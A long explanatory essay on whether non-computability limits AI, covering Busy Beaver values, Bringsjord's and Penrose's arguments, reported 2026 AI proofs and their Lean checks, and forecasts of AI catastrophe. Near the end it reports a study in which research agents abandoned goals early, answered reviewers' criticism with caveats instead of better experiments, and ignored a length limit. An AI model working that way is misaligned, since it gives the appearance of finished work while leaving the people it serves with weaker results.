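Being hard to define is different from being non-computable. Understanding, creativity and feeling are all hard to define, which may be why they seem to be beyond any algorithm. The halting problem is non-computable, yet it can be defined in one sentence. By contrast, nobody can say exactly which handwritten scrawls count as a 7, and people disagree about some of them, so there may not even be a definite function to compute. Programs can still read handwritten numbers well. Engineers did not have to define a 7 first, because they could train the programs on thousands of examples that people had labelled.

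## Whether non-computability would limit what AI can do

Even if some human ability is non-computable, computers might eventually match people at every task. People face only finitely many problems, and an approximate answer is often good enough. If the brain relies on a non-computable physical process, engineers might also build a machine that uses the same process.

### Every finite stretch of behaviour is computable

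As the twin primes example showed, only an infinite family of questions can be non-computable. For any finite set of questions, some program contains a table of the right answers, even if nobody knows which program it is. The halting problem, for instance, is non-computable only because it covers programs of every length.

A person's behaviour over a lifetime is finite too. A table could list the person's replies in every conversation they might have had, so unlike a recording of what they actually said, it could answer new questions. At 150 words a minute, an hour of conversation contains 9,000 words. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10³⁸⁷⁰⁰ possible strings of that length, most of them nonsense, and the table would give the person's reply at every point in each. A table for eighty years of conversation would be far larger but still finite. A table that included sights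 and sounds would also be finite, because the senses can distinguish only a limited number of signals per second. Some Turing machine could therefore match a lifetime of behaviour even if the mind behind it were non-computable.

An opponent of mechanism can fairly answer, as Penrose did, that such a table would be absurdly large. They can also argue that an ability is more than a list of performances. Someone who knows how to add can add numbers of any length, given enough paper, and uses the same method every time. In that sense an ability can cover infinitely many inputs, even though a person lives long enough to work through only finitely many of them.

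These are good answers, but they are about a program's length, its speed, and whether it keeps working as the inputs get longer. For a non-computable function, the shortest program that is right for all inputs up to some limit must grow without bound as the limit rises. Otherwise, programs below some fixed length would be enough for every limit. There are only finitely many of those, so one of them would work for infinitely many limits and hence for every input, making the function computable.

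However, the program may grow very slowly. Solving the halting problem for all programs up to *n* bits long requires knowing only how many of them halt, a number that takes about *n* bits to write down. A program with this number built in can run all of those programs in parallel until that many have halted, then report that the rest never will. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, the extra information would fit in a text message, although the run would take longer than any computer could last.

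Even with a proof that minds are non-computable, engineers would therefore not know which tasks to give up on. Someone would also have to show that people solve certain problems that no machine of practical size and speed could solve. Lucas, Penrose and Marks do not show this. Van Rooij and her colleagues have a theorem about speed, but it does not depend on minds being non-computable.

### The Busy Beaver function

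In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game to give a simple example of a non-computable function. The game involves all the Turing machines that have *n* states and use only the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape filled with 0s. Some of these machines halt and others run forever. Radó defined S(*n*) as the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes, and Σ(*n*) as the largest number of 1s that any of them leaves on the tape.

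A program that could compute S(*n*) could solve the halting problem for these machines. It would calculate S(*n*) and run a given machine for that many steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. Any number larger than S(*n*) would also work, so no program can compute even an upper bound on S(*n*) for every *n*. Both functions eventually outgrow every computable function.

For any single *n*, though, S(*n*) is just a number, and people have found the first few:

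| States | S(*n*), most steps | Σ(*n*), most 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 107 | 13 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 4,098 |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how long it took to settle the four-state and five-state cases. In 1963 Radó thought the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do so.

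In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration to attempt it. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and many never met. In spring 2024 one of them, known only as mxdys, released a complete proof for Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. It works as follows:

1. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many behave identically. The proof builds machines up one instruction at a time, adding an instruction only when the machine needs it, which leaves 181,385,789 to examine.
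2. Programs called deciders then deal with large families of machines. If a machine halts, a decider can simply run it. To show that a machine never halts, most deciders find a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point and no halting point, and that the machine's rules never lead out of.
3. Thirteen machines defeated all the deciders, so people wrote a separate proof for each. One of these machines settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another runs to almost 7,000 lines.

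The next value may be out of reach. One six-state machine halts only after more steps than a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Blanchard and colleagues also list six-state machines that nobody can yet classify, and they believe these machines pose hard mathematical problems.

Machines with more states can encode famous problems. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. One with 748 states halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory, is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that this machine runs for ever, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot even prove the value of S(20).

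### Bringsjord's argument from human progress

Selmer Bringsjord, who conceived the Lovelace test, sees human progress on this function as a sign that minds can do more than Turing machines. Bringsjord, Kellett and colleagues (2006), in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem*, argue that people hypercompute. Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, a sympathetic talk, gives the main premises. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument is:

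1. If the human mind can compute Σ(*n*), it can eventually compute Σ(*n* + 1).
2. People have computed Σ(*n*) for small *n*, so there is no value of *n* at which they must stop.
3. If mechanism is true, every person is a Turing machine whose complexity, measured in states and transitions, is at most some number *k*.
4. There are only finitely many such machines. Each gives the right value of Σ(*n*) for only finitely many *n*, because Σ outgrows every computable function. So there would be a value of *n* beyond which no person could go.
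5. This contradicts step 2, so mechanism is false.

Bringsjord and his co-authors use modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, because their argument is about what people could do, not just what they have done. They answer several objections at length and describe the argument as "intended to be formidable, not conclusive".

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 1, which says that people will never get stuck. No finite number of successes can establish that. People settled the five-state case eighteen years after the paper appeared, but even if this counts as a successful prediction, we can infer very little about all the other values from the five known ones. A program that merely stored those five values would have the same record.

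The way people settled the five-state case does not favour minds over machines either, because computers ran the deciders and checked the proof. Bringsjord could answer that people invented new deciders whenever the old ones failed, and that no program has this inventiveness. But a program that generated every possible Coq proof, shortest first, would eventually reach the same proof. It would take an extremely long time, but people might too if they had to continue to Σ(20).

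More generally, a program can find any value that people can prove from a fixed set of axioms. People could outdo every such program only if they could keep finding new axioms indefinitely and tell that they were true. ZF cannot prove the value for 748 states, and may fail for fewer, so premise 1 requires people to have this ability. Lucas and Penrose tried and failed to show that people have it, and Bringsjord's argument assumes it.

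Hertel offered "new numerical evidence" for Bringsjord's argument four years before the Coq proof. He started from 1,676,482 five-state machines that the usual methods had left undecided. His program coded the tape on either side of the machine's head as two numbers and looked for patterns in how these numbers changed. It then proved that the pattern would continue for ever, which showed that 1,468,620 of the machines, about 88%, never halt. Hertel calls this a tiny step towards validating the argument. But a program found the patterns and the proofs, so the result is better evidence of what programs can do.

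William Rapaport wrote the other side of a planned debate book with Bringsjord. His draft, *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is non-computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance, unlike the proof that the halting problem is non-computable. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI will not eventually match human intelligence. This is fair, although the lack of a proof does not show that thinking is computable.

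### When an approximation is enough

The deciders also show how well a program can do on a problem that no program can solve completely. They settled all but 13 of 181,385,789 machines. A program made from them could return "halts", "never halts" or "don't know", and would return "don't know" for about one in fourteen million five-state machines. Software engineers already work without a method that can check every possible program. If a tool cannot verify the program they have written, they can often simplify it.

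Some non-computable functions cannot be approximated even roughly. S(*n*) is one, since no program can compute an upper bound for it at every *n*. If human intelligence depended on getting such a function right for large *n*, machines would fail badly. But people do not seem to need anything like this to hold a conversation, diagnose an illness or drive a car. They do these things imperfectly, and a machine whose mistakes were no more frequent or serious would be as useful as a person.

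Even in mathematics, people sometimes rely on judgement that could be wrong. In his proof about four-state machines, Brady read "voluminous printouts" of what the last undecided machines did and satisfied himself that none would ever stop. He had no guarantee at the time, though the Coq proof later confirmed that he was right about S(4).

An opponent of mechanism could reply that the rare cases matter most. One new idea in physics may matter more than a million routine calculations, so a machine that handled everything except such ideas would leave the most important work to people. That is possible, but a new theory, once written down, is a finite text that a program could also print. The opponent would have to show that no practical search or learning method is likely to find such ideas, and this does not follow from non-computability alone.

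### Building machines that use the brain's physics

Suppose that approximations do fail, and that brains really can do something important that no digital computer can. This would limit AI only if AI had to run on digital computers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes this point in an essay on whether machines will become more intelligent than people. One of his arguments that they will at least reach the human level runs as follows:

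1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine within centuries, by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.

Chalmers adds that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent this. Lucas would reject the first premise and Penrose the second. Chalmers thinks both are wrong about minds, but his reply does not depend on this. He says an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. As he reads Penrose, the brain is still a mechanical system that relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes, and he sees no reason people could not build artificial systems that use the same processes.

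Chalmers says much the same about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that the brain does not work by following rules about symbols. Even if Dreyfus was right, his argument was a problem only for AI built to follow such rules, and engineers could use some other process, such as a network of simple connected units. They have since built language models in roughly this way.

Penrose's conjecture would be a much more serious obstacle. Engineers knew how to build neural networks, but nobody has an equation for the non-computable result of objective reduction or knows how it could help anyone understand a proof, so no one could design a device to exploit it today. AI companies can copy a program onto thousands of computers, but if they had to replace their digital chips with something like living microtubules, they might have to build or grow each device separately.

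Improving them might also be hard. Chalmers notes that some ways of producing intelligence do not lead easily to greater intelligence. Having children is one, and emulating brains may be another, since making an emulation more exact does not make it more intelligent. If Penrose is right, AI could be slower and more expensive to develop, but not impossible.

Chalmers considers another argument that people can build human-level AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. One objection is that evolution depended on extraordinary luck or a history too complex to repeat. A stronger objection is that if a non-physical mind affects what the brain does, engineers may be unable to emulate or create it, whatever materials they use. Gödel and Marks believe that the mind is more than the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some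 forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that a non-physical process changes behaviour in a way that no machine could imitate. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

### Capability without consciousness

Searle would object to the third premise because he thinks a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind, just as his Chinese room gives all the right answers without understanding them. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. If machines designed better medicines and weapons than any person could, they would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

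A fact about consciousness would therefore limit capability only if consciousness performed a function that nothing else could. Penrose believes it does, because he thinks a computer could not even simulate the physical action that produces awareness. If he is right, an unconscious machine should eventually fail at something conscious people can do, and testers could look for that failure without first settling what consciousness is. If they never found one, they still could not tell whether the machine was conscious or could do the same things without consciousness.

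Non-computable physics would not explain consciousness. Penrose finds it hard to see how computation could produce an inner life. Chalmers replied in his review of *Shadows of the Mind* that it is just as hard to see how a quantum process in microtubules could produce one. An engineer might build a device that used such a process to outperform every digital computer and still not know whether the device felt anything.

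### A limit on AI that does not require special human powers

There are also theorems that limit AI systems without supposing that minds are non-computable. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the terms very strictly, for a system that may answer a question or abstain:

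- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Failing on a single such problem is enough to disqualify it.

One of their examples is a system A that checks whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they always stop. In the simplest case, A itself always stops and gives the same answer each time. The proof is then close to Penrose's first argument:

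1. Write a program P that runs A on P's own text. If A answers "well-behaved", P goes into an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, P stops at once.
2. If A answered "well-behaved", P would loop for ever and the answer would be wrong. A is accurate, so it does not give this answer.
3. P therefore stops, and so it is well-behaved.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and prove that P is well-behaved. A cannot give that answer, so it does not have human-level reasoning.

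A longer version of the proof covers systems that behave randomly or may never stop. Improving A so that it can handle P does not help, because there is another program that the improved system cannot handle.

The theorem also holds for finite problems. For any time limit T, there is a program that does not stop within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" about it if A has slightly less than T steps to decide. The program runs A on itself and stops as soon as A answers that it will not stop in time, which would make that answer false. People who trust A can prove the right answer in a few lines, however large T is. Giving A a table of answers would not help, because the program would respond to the table's answer in the same way. Finite problems are still computable, because a different machine could have the right answer in its table.

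Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the accuracy requirement. They consider systems that always stop and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it. They prove similar limits for other questions about programs, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

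Panigrahy and Sharan say their aim differs from that of Lucas and Penrose, and that they do not claim to separate human reasoning from AI in general. Their result separates people only from systems that are both accurate and trusted. The people in the proof need no special insight, because they solve the problem by assuming that A is accurate. If A were not accurate, their proof could lead them to a false conclusion. A second program that took A's accuracy as an axiom could give the same proof.

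The definition of human-level reasoning is also stricter than the ordinary idea. Panigrahy and Sharan compare A to a chess program that struggles with positions most players can solve, and say such a program would arguably not be at the human level. But a chess position is the same problem for everyone, whereas P's behavior depends only on A's answer. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could fail on problems like P and still solve a vast number of interesting ones. Current language models already fail to meet the definition of accuracy, since they sometimes give wrong answers.

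People face the same kind of limit, as Whiteley argued in reply to Lucas, and showing this does not require a self-referential sentence. For example, someone could wire a lamp to come on if and only if a particular mathematician says it will stay off. If she never says anything false, she cannot say the lamp will stay off, because saying so would turn it on, but a colleague who trusts her can say it.

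## What AI results in mathematics, chess and research show

Lucas and Penrose both argued that people can do something in mathematics that machines cannot, so mathematics is the fairest place to test their view. In 2017 Penrose told The Telegraph that human minds achieve things "that even the most powerful supercomputer cannot". The remark appears in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, a Chess.com article about a puzzle he composed, which was meant to show this difference between minds and computers.

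Strictly, his logical arguments are meant to show less than this, only that no algorithm captures the whole collection of proof methods people could ever use. A program could prove every theorem in every mathematics journal without capturing that whole collection. Lucas, too, accepted that another machine might succeed where one had failed.

A looser prediction is easier to test. If computers lack insight, they should do worst on problems that need a new idea, however fast they calculate. The mathematician Patrick Andrews reads Penrose this way in *Shadows of the Mind* (2001), a review in Plus. He takes Penrose's book to claim that a computer could never discover some things that are obvious to a human mathematician, such as that a certain computation will never end or that a certain chess position is a draw.

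### Chess positions that people can judge at a glance

In the position from *Shadows of the Mind*, a wall of locked pawns divides the board. Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but these pieces cannot get through the wall, so White can draw by moving the king behind it. Deep Thought, one of the strongest chess computers of its time, played White and captured a rook with a pawn, which broke the wall and left White in a hopeless position. Andrews explains that the machine could look ahead through long sequences of moves but had no concept of a barrier.

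The Penrose Institute, which Penrose founded to study consciousness through physics, published a similar puzzle in 2017. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, yet White can easily draw. All the black pieces except the bishops are stuck on one side of the board with no legal moves. The bishops can move only on dark squares, so they cannot attack the white king while it stays on light squares. As long as White captures no rook and moves no pawns, Black's other pieces stay stuck. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, the game is a draw.

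Chess programs misjudged this position badly. In ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), the chess journalist Frederic Friedel reports that a program called Fritz 13 put Black ahead by the equivalent of 31.72 pawns. Another, Houdini 5.01, gave Black a lead of 24.91 pawns after looking 17 moves ahead for each side. Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020) quotes Penrose's explanation that a computer assumes Black will win because of the number of pieces, but "a human will look at this and know quickly that is not the case".

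Programs of this kind search sequences of moves to some depth, then estimate who is ahead, largely by counting pieces. In this position the count is much the same after 17 moves as at the start, and a draw under the fifty-move rule would come much later. The three bishops can move in so many ways that the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with depth. The Penrose Institute said that searching them would take more computing power than exists on Earth.

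That may be true of sequences of moves, but there are far fewer positions. If White moves only the king, a position depends only on where the king and the remaining bishops are and whose turn it is. The king has at most 64 squares, and there are 5,489 ways to place up to three bishops on the 32 dark squares. That makes about 700,000 positions at most, which a program could check in seconds if it stored the ones it had already checked. With one bishop instead of three, there are about 4,000. Friedel found that his old copy of Fritz found the draw within seconds once he removed two bishops.

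Most deciders for the Busy Beaver problem look for a set of situations that a machine can never leave. Someone who sees that White's king is safe forever has found such a set of chess positions without listing them. This method is better than the one the engines used, but an algorithm could use it too.

Friedel also doubts that the puzzle is a good test, because a program can misjudge the position and still play it correctly. He expects chess programs to hold the draw as White, though he had not checked whether older ones would take a rook. He prefers a study he published in 1992, in which White must give up even more material to draw. A program that counts pieces would choose the wrong plan in that position and lose.

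These programs date from 2017 or earlier, so we can't infer from their scores how current programs would do. No chess position could show that insight is non-computable, because chess has finitely many positions and some program therefore plays all of them perfectly. The puzzles exposed a weakness in one way of programming a computer. Andrews suggested in 2001 that a machine could get around such weaknesses by putting a problem into several different forms and looking for patterns larger than a single step.

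### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test, since nobody knows in advance which method will work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the recent run of results from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a counterexample to the conjecture, which had stood for about eighty years.

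The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching an infinite speed. This was one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with the same prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen, a result the company announced in September.

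According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI had given the same model all six prize problems that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, 706 by Understanding AI's count.

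On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had already confirmed the conjecture for trillions of zeros. But there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could not prove it.

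Penrose's first argument is about statements of this kind, because this one amounts to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample never halts. Koellner gave an example of a system that nobody knew to be consistent. If the new proof is right, it also shows that this system is consistent, and a computer helped to establish that.

According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps. He warned that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense".

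A person may also have solved the problem without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written unaided. Mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct, the Riemann hypothesis is not an example of a problem that only a machine or only a person can solve.

### Who checked the proofs

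Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Nobody could read it all. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone must also make sure that this statement is the real problem. Volunteers from the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, did both. They published their findings a day later on the Lean community blog, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

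- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several programs guards against a bug in any one of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs, but that separately written versions are unlikely to share the same one. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published a record of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the main theorems rest on no unproved assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

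The checks on the other results are less complete. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stood two weeks after its release, and Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* mentions the October results. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also published a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, with no outside force on the fluid. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis.

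| Result | Checks so far | Still open | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians broadly agree that the proof is correct | What the 166-page paper, which several mathematicians find almost unreadable, can teach them | NPR |
| Hundreds of further results (OpenAI, October) | Mathematicians are still assessing them | How many are correct, and how many matter | Live Science |
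| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify both the statement and the proof | Why the proof works, and whether it will win the prize | Lean community blog, International Business Times |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | Nobody outside the team has reported a check | A numerical certificate that the proof needs and the team has not released | Hindustan Times |

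Hindustan Times also reported that no outsider had confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis was stated correctly in Alpöge's code, but the Lean and Mathlib communities had published such a check several days earlier.

### Research without a proof checker

AI systems have done much worse at research in which no program can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and full access to the web, where the answer was not available. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

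Both papers were firmly rejected, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the original researchers. But the agents dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial data sets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with over half their money unspent.

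The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems found many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, and they ignored the conference's length limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

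Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI systems had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the papers were bad enough that it made no difference. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

None of the agents' failures involves a task that is known to be non-computable. The agents did show poor judgement, which a supporter of Penrose might see as the lack of insight he predicted. But a program can keep track of a budget and start again when an experiment fails, and a person who did neither would also write a bad paper.

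Feedback may explain part of the difference between these studies and the results in mathematics. An agent writing a proof in Lean can check at once whether a step is valid, while an agent studying AI gets only opinions about whether its evidence is convincing, and can respond by adding caveats. Feedback is probably not the full explanation, since the agents apparently found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof before it was verified in Lean, which took another 17 hours. Mathematicians had also spent years narrowing that problem down, and the agents had a precise statement to prove.

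### What the proofs can settle

Once a computer has done a piece of mathematics, the claim that computers cannot do it is refuted. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis lies entirely within one fixed formal system, so, as with the Busy Beaver values, a program that listed every proof would eventually have reached it. Proving the hypothesis therefore required no non-computable power from either a person or a machine. If people have such a power, they must need it for something else, such as recognising new axioms.

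This would be true even if nobody had built an AI system, and it leaves out the practical difficulty. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts 1,000 characters long. The number theorist Frank Calegari, borrowing an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, compared Alpöge to someone who walks into a library of every possible book and picks out the one containing the proof. Nobody could find that book by checking the books one by one. Claude must have had some way of telling promising ideas from useless ones, and it did this on digital computers. That ability is a large part of what people mean by insight in a mathematician.

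Alpöge's choice of approach may have been essential, so the proof does not show that Claude could have produced it alone. OpenAI's agents seem to have had less help with Navier–Stokes, although the company had heard that other people were close to solving prize problems. These are reasons to be careful about how much credit the AI systems deserve, but they do not suggest that the human contribution was non-computable.

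These results do not refute Penrose's claim about the totality of human proof methods. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's work have a formal proof that they never accept false proofs, but that formal proof assumes set theory. Gödel's second theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Penrose would say that people can see that the axioms of set theory are true because they understand them. A mechanist could answer that people trust set theory partly because mathematicians have long used it without finding a contradiction, and that a program could weigh the same evidence.

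No finite record of proofs could refute or confirm Penrose's claim. To refute it by experiment, one would have to show that some program could keep up with people however far they extended their axioms, and to confirm it, that people could always go further than any program.

The proofs also don't show whether Claude understands mathematics or is conscious. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has overtaken people in what may be the most difficult kind of mental work. Both views could be right, because De Toffoli and Duede are asking what people have learned from the proof, while Yates is comparing what AI and people can do.

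Penrose could likewise accept that the proof is correct and deny that Claude understood any of it, and a file of Lean code could not prove him wrong. But this answer would weaken his argument, because he inferred that something non-computable happens in the brain from what mathematicians can prove. If a machine without understanding can prove the same theorems, then proving them is not evidence of anything non-computable. He would have to rely entirely on his claim about the totality, which only the logical argument supports.

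### Human insight in the training data

A defender of non-computability can also reply that the insight in these proofs is human. Language models learn from a great deal of mathematics that people have written, and perhaps they only recombine ideas that non-computable minds had first.

The Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by Claude agents is an impressive feat of translation and engineering, but it is poor evidence that a machine can have a new mathematical idea. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents could follow a published argument. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents wrote the 13 million lines in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human project to do this, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics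 from the result.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a disputed case. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, partly using OpenAI's tools, into which they had put their drafts. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on this material and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release, but it cannot rule out that data from their use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped to improve its models.

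The reply is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody had published a proof for Claude to copy. Claude surely drew on earlier mathematics, but so does every mathematician. If it combined old ideas into a proof that experts had failed to find for 167 years, then an algorithm can combine ideas in this way. One could still insist that the old ideas had a non-computable origin, but that would not limit what AI systems can do as long as they have access to what people have written.

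Several kinds of evidence would help to test how much the systems depend on human insight:

- A company could let outsiders search a model's training data for the key steps of a proof. This would be the most direct way to settle the dispute about Buckmaster's drafts.
- Researchers could train a model only on texts written before a certain year, then give it problems that people solved later. Success would show that it did not need the later ideas.
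- Researchers could give a program only some axioms and a proof checker, and let it learn by trial and error. Programs have already learned to play chess and Go extremely well from the rules alone, without studying human games.

Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished questions for a similar reason. Their agents failed, which is some evidence that current systems do worse when no one has written down the answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against this.

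A program that rediscovered much of modern mathematics from axioms alone would refute the training-data reply. If a program tried this and failed, the reply would look stronger, but the missing ingredient could still be computable. A child who grew up without teachers or books would be unlikely to rediscover even calculus, so a fair test would compare the program with people who had been taught equally little.

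## The argument applied to forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI utopia

Some people expect AI to wipe out humanity, and others expect it to end disease and poverty. Both groups think machines will become far more capable than people. Several opponents of mechanism claim to have refuted both forecasts by showing that machines will never match the human mind. But they still have to show that this limit would prevent machines from doing such harm or good.

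### The two kinds of forecast

The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a television interview in December 2014 that AI, once developed, would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The computer scientist Mark Bishop's 2015 chapter *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* quotes this forecast to dispute it. A review of Marks's book on the Irish news site Gript collects similar warnings. Elon Musk said in 2017 that "people should be really concerned" about AI, and Bill Gates said in 2019 that it would bring mainly benefits at first but become a concern a few decades later. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

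The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known optimist. WGBH's *the ethics of the singularity* (2015) describes the optimists' hope that AI will rid the world of disease and extend human life beyond its biological limits. Dembski, a critic, summarises Kurzweil's forecast in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*. In this forecast, machines match and then surpass people, and people merge with the machines and eventually leave their bodies to live on as software. In the final stage, intelligence spreads through space and the universe "wakes up".

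Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a more restrained forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Amodei had also signed the statement about extinction. The two positions are consistent because a machine that can design medicines may also be able to design weapons.

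Many forecasts of both kinds rely on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. People now often call this intelligence explosion the singularity. Chalmers puts the argument in three premises, again barring a disaster or a decision to stop:

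1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, AI above the human level will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI above the human level, superintelligence will follow soon after. This is AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Opponents of mechanism usually attack the first premise. If they are right, there will be no intelligence explosion of this kind, and so neither the catastrophe nor the utopia that would follow from it. But some catastrophes and benefits do not need an explosion, because a program worse than people at most things could still design a deadly virus or a cure for malaria.

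### Whether machines could replace people or rule them

Marks argues that machines cannot replace people because computers only carry out algorithms, while people also have the non-computable abilities to create and understand. Mind Matters' *Marks* presents his talk "AI Apocalypse: Will Thinking Machines Replace Humans?" with extracts from his book.

Even if Marks were right about creativity and understanding, his conclusion would be ambiguous, because it could mean that no machine will ever be a person or that no machine will be able to do a person's job. A machine that could never be a person, or replace a friend or a parent, might still do the job of a translator or a lawyer.

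The argument also doesn't show that machines are safe, because people can let a machine decide what happens to others without believing that it understands the decision. The Gript reviewer agrees with Marks that machines are only machines, but thinks the real risk is that people will put them in charge. His example is courts that base sentences and parole on an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The designers of such systems often cannot explain their outputs.

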